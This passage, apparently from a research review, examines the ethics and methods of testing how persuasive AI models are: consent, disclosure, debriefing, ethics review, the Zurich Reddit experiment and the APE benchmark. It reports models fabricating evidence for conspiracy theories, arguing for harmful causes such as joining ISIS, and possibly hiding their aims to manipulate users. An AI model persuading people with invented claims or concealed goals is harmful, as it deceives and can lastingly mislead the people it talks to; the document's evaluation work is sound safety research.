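Participants aren't really free to stop if they lose their pay by leaving. Hackenburg and colleagues required only two rounds of conversation for the full fee, and people stayed for seven on average. But anyone who leaves early may miss the debriefing. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of people, roughly 2,500 in all, dropped out after random assignment and before the final questions. Some of them had presumably read persuasive messages by then. Evaluators can send them the debriefing through the recruitment website.

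### How much to tell participants

People can't fully consent to an attempt at persuasion that they don't know about. If they do know, they may resist, and the test then measures how persuasive the AI is when people are on their guard.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found little sign of this. They asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4, which argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the standard version, and by 9.1 points among 132 people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 6 points, so the warning may have weakened the effect somewhat. Still, the researchers estimated a probability of 97% or more that at least half of the effect remained despite the warning.

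*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosure reduces persuasion. Before discussing policy issues with a chatbot, some participants saw a card that revealed its persuasive purpose, while a control group saw the same card without that information. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 issues, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the method pulls each issue's estimate towards the overall average. People who saw the disclosure wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 against 3.0), so the effect wasn't simply a result of them leaving sooner.

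*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) concludes that even a general warning may be enough to make people more resistant. In one of its studies, some participants also learned the motives of the model they were about to talk to.

On balance, disclosure probably weakens persuasion, by an amount that depends on the topic and the wording. A real manipulator wouldn't announce its aim, so full disclosure in a safety test could make a model look safer than it is.

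A reasonable compromise is to tell all participants in the consent form that an AI may try to change their views and may say false things, and to withhold only the details. In their experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues got informed consent but didn't tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI. Evaluators could also give a random half of the participants the details beforehand to measure how much disclosure changes the result.

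### How long a changed opinion lasts

If the test works, some participants leave with a new opinion. In the expert-persuader experiments, 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI.

Most of the persuasive effect fades, but some remains. In the study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained one month after people talked to GPT-4o. In the expert-persuader experiments, about 15%, or 1.9 points, remained after a median of 10 months.

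Opinions therefore seem to move back quickly at first and then slowly. If the effect had shrunk to 40% of its size every month, only 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.01% would have been left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and issues, but evaluators shouldn't assume that a change will disappear if they wait.

An average of 1.9 points also doesn't show how the change was spread across participants. Everyone might have moved by 1.9 points, which hardly matters, or one person in ten might have moved by 19 and the rest not at all. The harm also depends on the topic. Any newspaper can slightly change someone's view of a tax policy, but a lasting false belief about a vaccine could make them ill.

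The study of 19 models used a politically balanced set of issues, so the AI wasn't pushing participants as a group to the left or the right. This does less to protect each participant, who still heard only one side.

### What a debriefing can undo

The best evidence on debriefing comes from experiments in which the AI lied. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. The consent form warned participants that information in the study might not be accurate.

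People who had heard the case for the theory then went through a debriefing in two stages:

1. They read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims.
2. They talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, and which rebutted each false claim.

| Average change in belief, in points out of 100 | GPT-4o without safeguards | Standard GPT-4o |
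|---|---|---|
| After the AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change during the debriefing | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because the researchers estimated them in different ways.)

One participant was 49% confident that the government uses chemtrails (supposed chemicals in aircraft trails) to control behaviour. This person's confidence rose to 99% after the conversation with the AI and fell to 10% after the debriefing.

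These results are encouraging, but people gave their final rating immediately after the correction. If the effect of the correction fades faster than that of the original argument, some of the false belief could come back. People who have just learned that an AI lied to them also know which answer the researchers hope for, and this may influence their rating.

The debriefing was also a second round of AI persuasion, and it left people more sceptical of the theory they had discussed than they were before the study. That is probably good for them in this case, since a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. But the first conversation had also increased their trust in AI and their belief in other conspiracy theories. The final rating did not measure either change, and the debriefing may not have reversed them.

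Telling participants what happened may do little to undo the persuasion unless they also get a rebuttal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book with the help of an AI that was secretly promoting sponsored ones. When they found out which books were sponsored and could swap theirs for cash, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Some may have kept the book because they liked it, so this doesn't show that the AI was still influencing them.

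Debriefing people is harder on policy questions, because there is often no correct opinion for them to return to. Evaluators can still correct false claims and show the best arguments for the other side, but they have to find the false claims first. In the study of 19 models, about 19% of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked were mostly inaccurate. The conversations began in December 2024 and the fact-checking in April 2025, so the earliest participants couldn't have received corrections based on the fact-checking.

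Participants are also bad at spotting falsehoods. In the expert-persuader experiments, the share of false claims that people heard barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A general warning that some statements may be false therefore gives little protection. Having an AI check the transcript straight away, as in the conspiracy experiments, seems better, though the AI can make mistakes too.

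### Tests that need less repair

Evaluators can avoid some of the harm by telling the model to use only accurate claims. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did this with the standard GPT-4o, the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Participants' belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. This instruction makes the test safer but less useful to an evaluator who wants to know what a dishonest user could achieve.

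However, allowing a model to lie doesn't always make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama 3.1 to use fabricated information. It made slightly more inaccurate claims than the version told to provide information, but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Evaluators should therefore have a specific reason for asking a model to lie, rather than assuming that lying will reveal its full persuasive ability.

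Evaluators could also have the AI persuade people of something true. In the experiment with safeguards removed, GPT-4o lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 12.1 points when it argued against them and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for them, a difference that could be due to chance. If models were always as persuasive when correcting false beliefs as when promoting them, evaluators could measure a model's ability to mislead by asking it to correct people's mistakes, and participants would be better informed afterward.

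However, in a later experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than Gemini 3 Pro did (23.2 points versus 16.1) but lowered it less (17.1 points versus 25.3). Testing how well models persuade people of true things can show that a model is persuasive, but it is a poor way to rank models by how well they mislead.

### Who reviews these tests

Three bodies approved the study of 19 models: a University of Oxford ethics committee, a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) committee that oversees research on people. An Oxford committee and the institute's board also approved the expert-persuader experiments. This is a good arrangement because the university committees are outside the organisation that wants the results.

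The MIT committee judged the conspiracy experiments exempt, even though the AI could invent evidence. Exempt studies normally fit a category that the rules treat as low-risk. That label seems to understate the risk of telling people lies about conspiracies, and the careful debriefing did more to protect participants than the exemption did.

Companies often have no legal duty to get this kind of review when they test their own models, so much is left to their judgement. In its 2024 study, Anthropic avoided topics on which many people have firm views, mainly because it expected such views to be harder to change. This also limited the harm, since a new opinion on a topic such as the rules for space exploration is unlikely to affect anyone's life. Anthropic ruled out staging AI disinformation campaigns in the real world because it considered them dangerous and unethical.

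The prompt that let models make up facts would have produced 280 arguments, one for each combination of 5 models and 56 claims, and three people read each argument. Anthropic doesn't mention an ethics board, a consent form or a debriefing. It may have had all three, but an outsider can't tell whether anyone corrected the invented facts for those readers. It is also unclear who reviewed OpenAI's ChangeMyView test and what its raters agreed to.

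A company could fix much of this by publishing its consent form, pay and debriefing along with its results, and by giving an outside reviewer the power to stop a test. Working with a university can also bring in an independent committee.

Researchers also have to protect what participants write. In the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues withheld the transcripts because they often contain personal data, and because transcripts labelled with attitude change could help someone train a more persuasive model. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues published their participants' conversations online. This makes their work easier to check, but people describing a conspiracy theory they half believe may reveal a lot about themselves.

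### The Zurich experiment and what archived posts avoid

In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView and posted them from accounts that looked like ordinary users. Some of the accounts claimed invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, and for some comments the AI tailored its argument to traits that another model had inferred from the poster's history. Users didn't know they were arguing with an AI or taking part in an experiment. According to the university, its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers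 decided not to publish their results. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as an example of the severe ethical concerns that human experiments can raise.

Showing archived posts to consenting raters avoids most of the problems with the Zurich experiment. The raters know they are in a study, and nobody deceives the original posters or guesses at their private traits. But the posters still haven't agreed to the use of their posts.

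With this approach, evaluators can't observe the reaction of the person who held the view. The Zurich researchers could see whether an unsuspecting poster who cared about the question gave the AI a delta, whereas a rater can only guess whether the poster would have. Consenting participants who share the poster's view fill part of the gap, because evaluators can measure their attitude change. But they know they are in a study, and they are paid to read an argument they might have scrolled past at home. Properly informed participants can't fully show how unsuspecting people behave, and although that is a real loss, it doesn't justify experimenting on people without their consent.

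### Tests with simulated listeners

No ethics committee should let an AI try to talk volunteers into joining a terrorist group, even if they consent. For topics this dangerous, Kowal and colleagues built the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), in which language models play both sides of the conversation. It scores whether the model in the persuader role tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds.

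The evaluation has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and topics that are plainly harmful, such as violent crime. A test conversation works like this:

1. One model gets a statement and an instruction to persuade the user to believe it.
2. A second model plays a user who doubts the statement, with a starting belief between 0 and 20 out of 100.
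3. The first model replies, and the conversation can continue for several rounds.
4. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether the latest reply tries to persuade the user. A separate check identifies refusals.

A reply can count as an attempt, a refusal, or an answer that doesn't try to persuade. For example, GPT-4o mini told a simulated user that hitting strangers with a wrench could be "a necessary, albeit extreme, wake-up call", which counted as an attempt. Qwen3-32B was asked to argue for posing as a teenager to exploit children online, but it described how police use fake profiles to catch offenders, so its reply didn't count as an attempt.

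Many of the models tested in 2025 often tried to persuade, even on some harmful topics. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but evaluators can run the same test on a new model without recruiting human participants.

Scoring attempts also avoids a weakness of other simulations. Simulated listeners often don't change their beliefs the way people do, and AI judges often disagree with people about which arguments persuade. It is easier to judge whether a message is trying to persuade. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used the same method to check whether their models followed instructions. They report that the method agreed with human coders 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66, which is about as well as the coders agreed with one another. People had to read some of the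 messages to measure this agreement, so even APE needs a few raters, who need warnings and the right to stop.

However, a model's willingness to persuade doesn't show how persuasive it is. A willing model may argue badly, and a model that refuses may be very persuasive once somebody gets around its safeguards. The conspiracy experiments measured both attempts and effects. These are the results when four models had instructions to argue for a theory:

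| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points |

The attempt rate explains why GPT-5.2 stands out. The model usually argued against the theory rather than for it, and people believed the theory less afterwards. But the low rate doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 would be a weak persuader if it complied.

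The experiment that required accurate claims separates willingness from effectiveness more clearly. The instruction reduced the attempt rate only from 97% to 85%, while the effect on belief fell by more than 60%. We can work out how persuasive the model was when it did try:

average effect = p × e + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of conversations in which the model tried, e is the average effect when it tried, and r is the average effect when it didn't. With an overall average effect of 4.55 points, p = 0.852 and r = −14.4 points, e is about 7.8 points. The model was therefore about a third less persuasive even when it tried, which an attempt score would not have shown.

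APE also tests only whether a model obeys a direct instruction. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead build a user's trust over time and hide its aim. A model that refuses every request to argue for undermining human control could still do this.

Combining the two kinds of test, by multiplying a model's attempt rate on harmful topics by its measured effect on ordinary policy questions, could be misleading. A model that moves people 10 points on rail fares might move almost nobody towards terrorism. It might also move a few vulnerable people a long way, which would not show up in the average from a paid survey.
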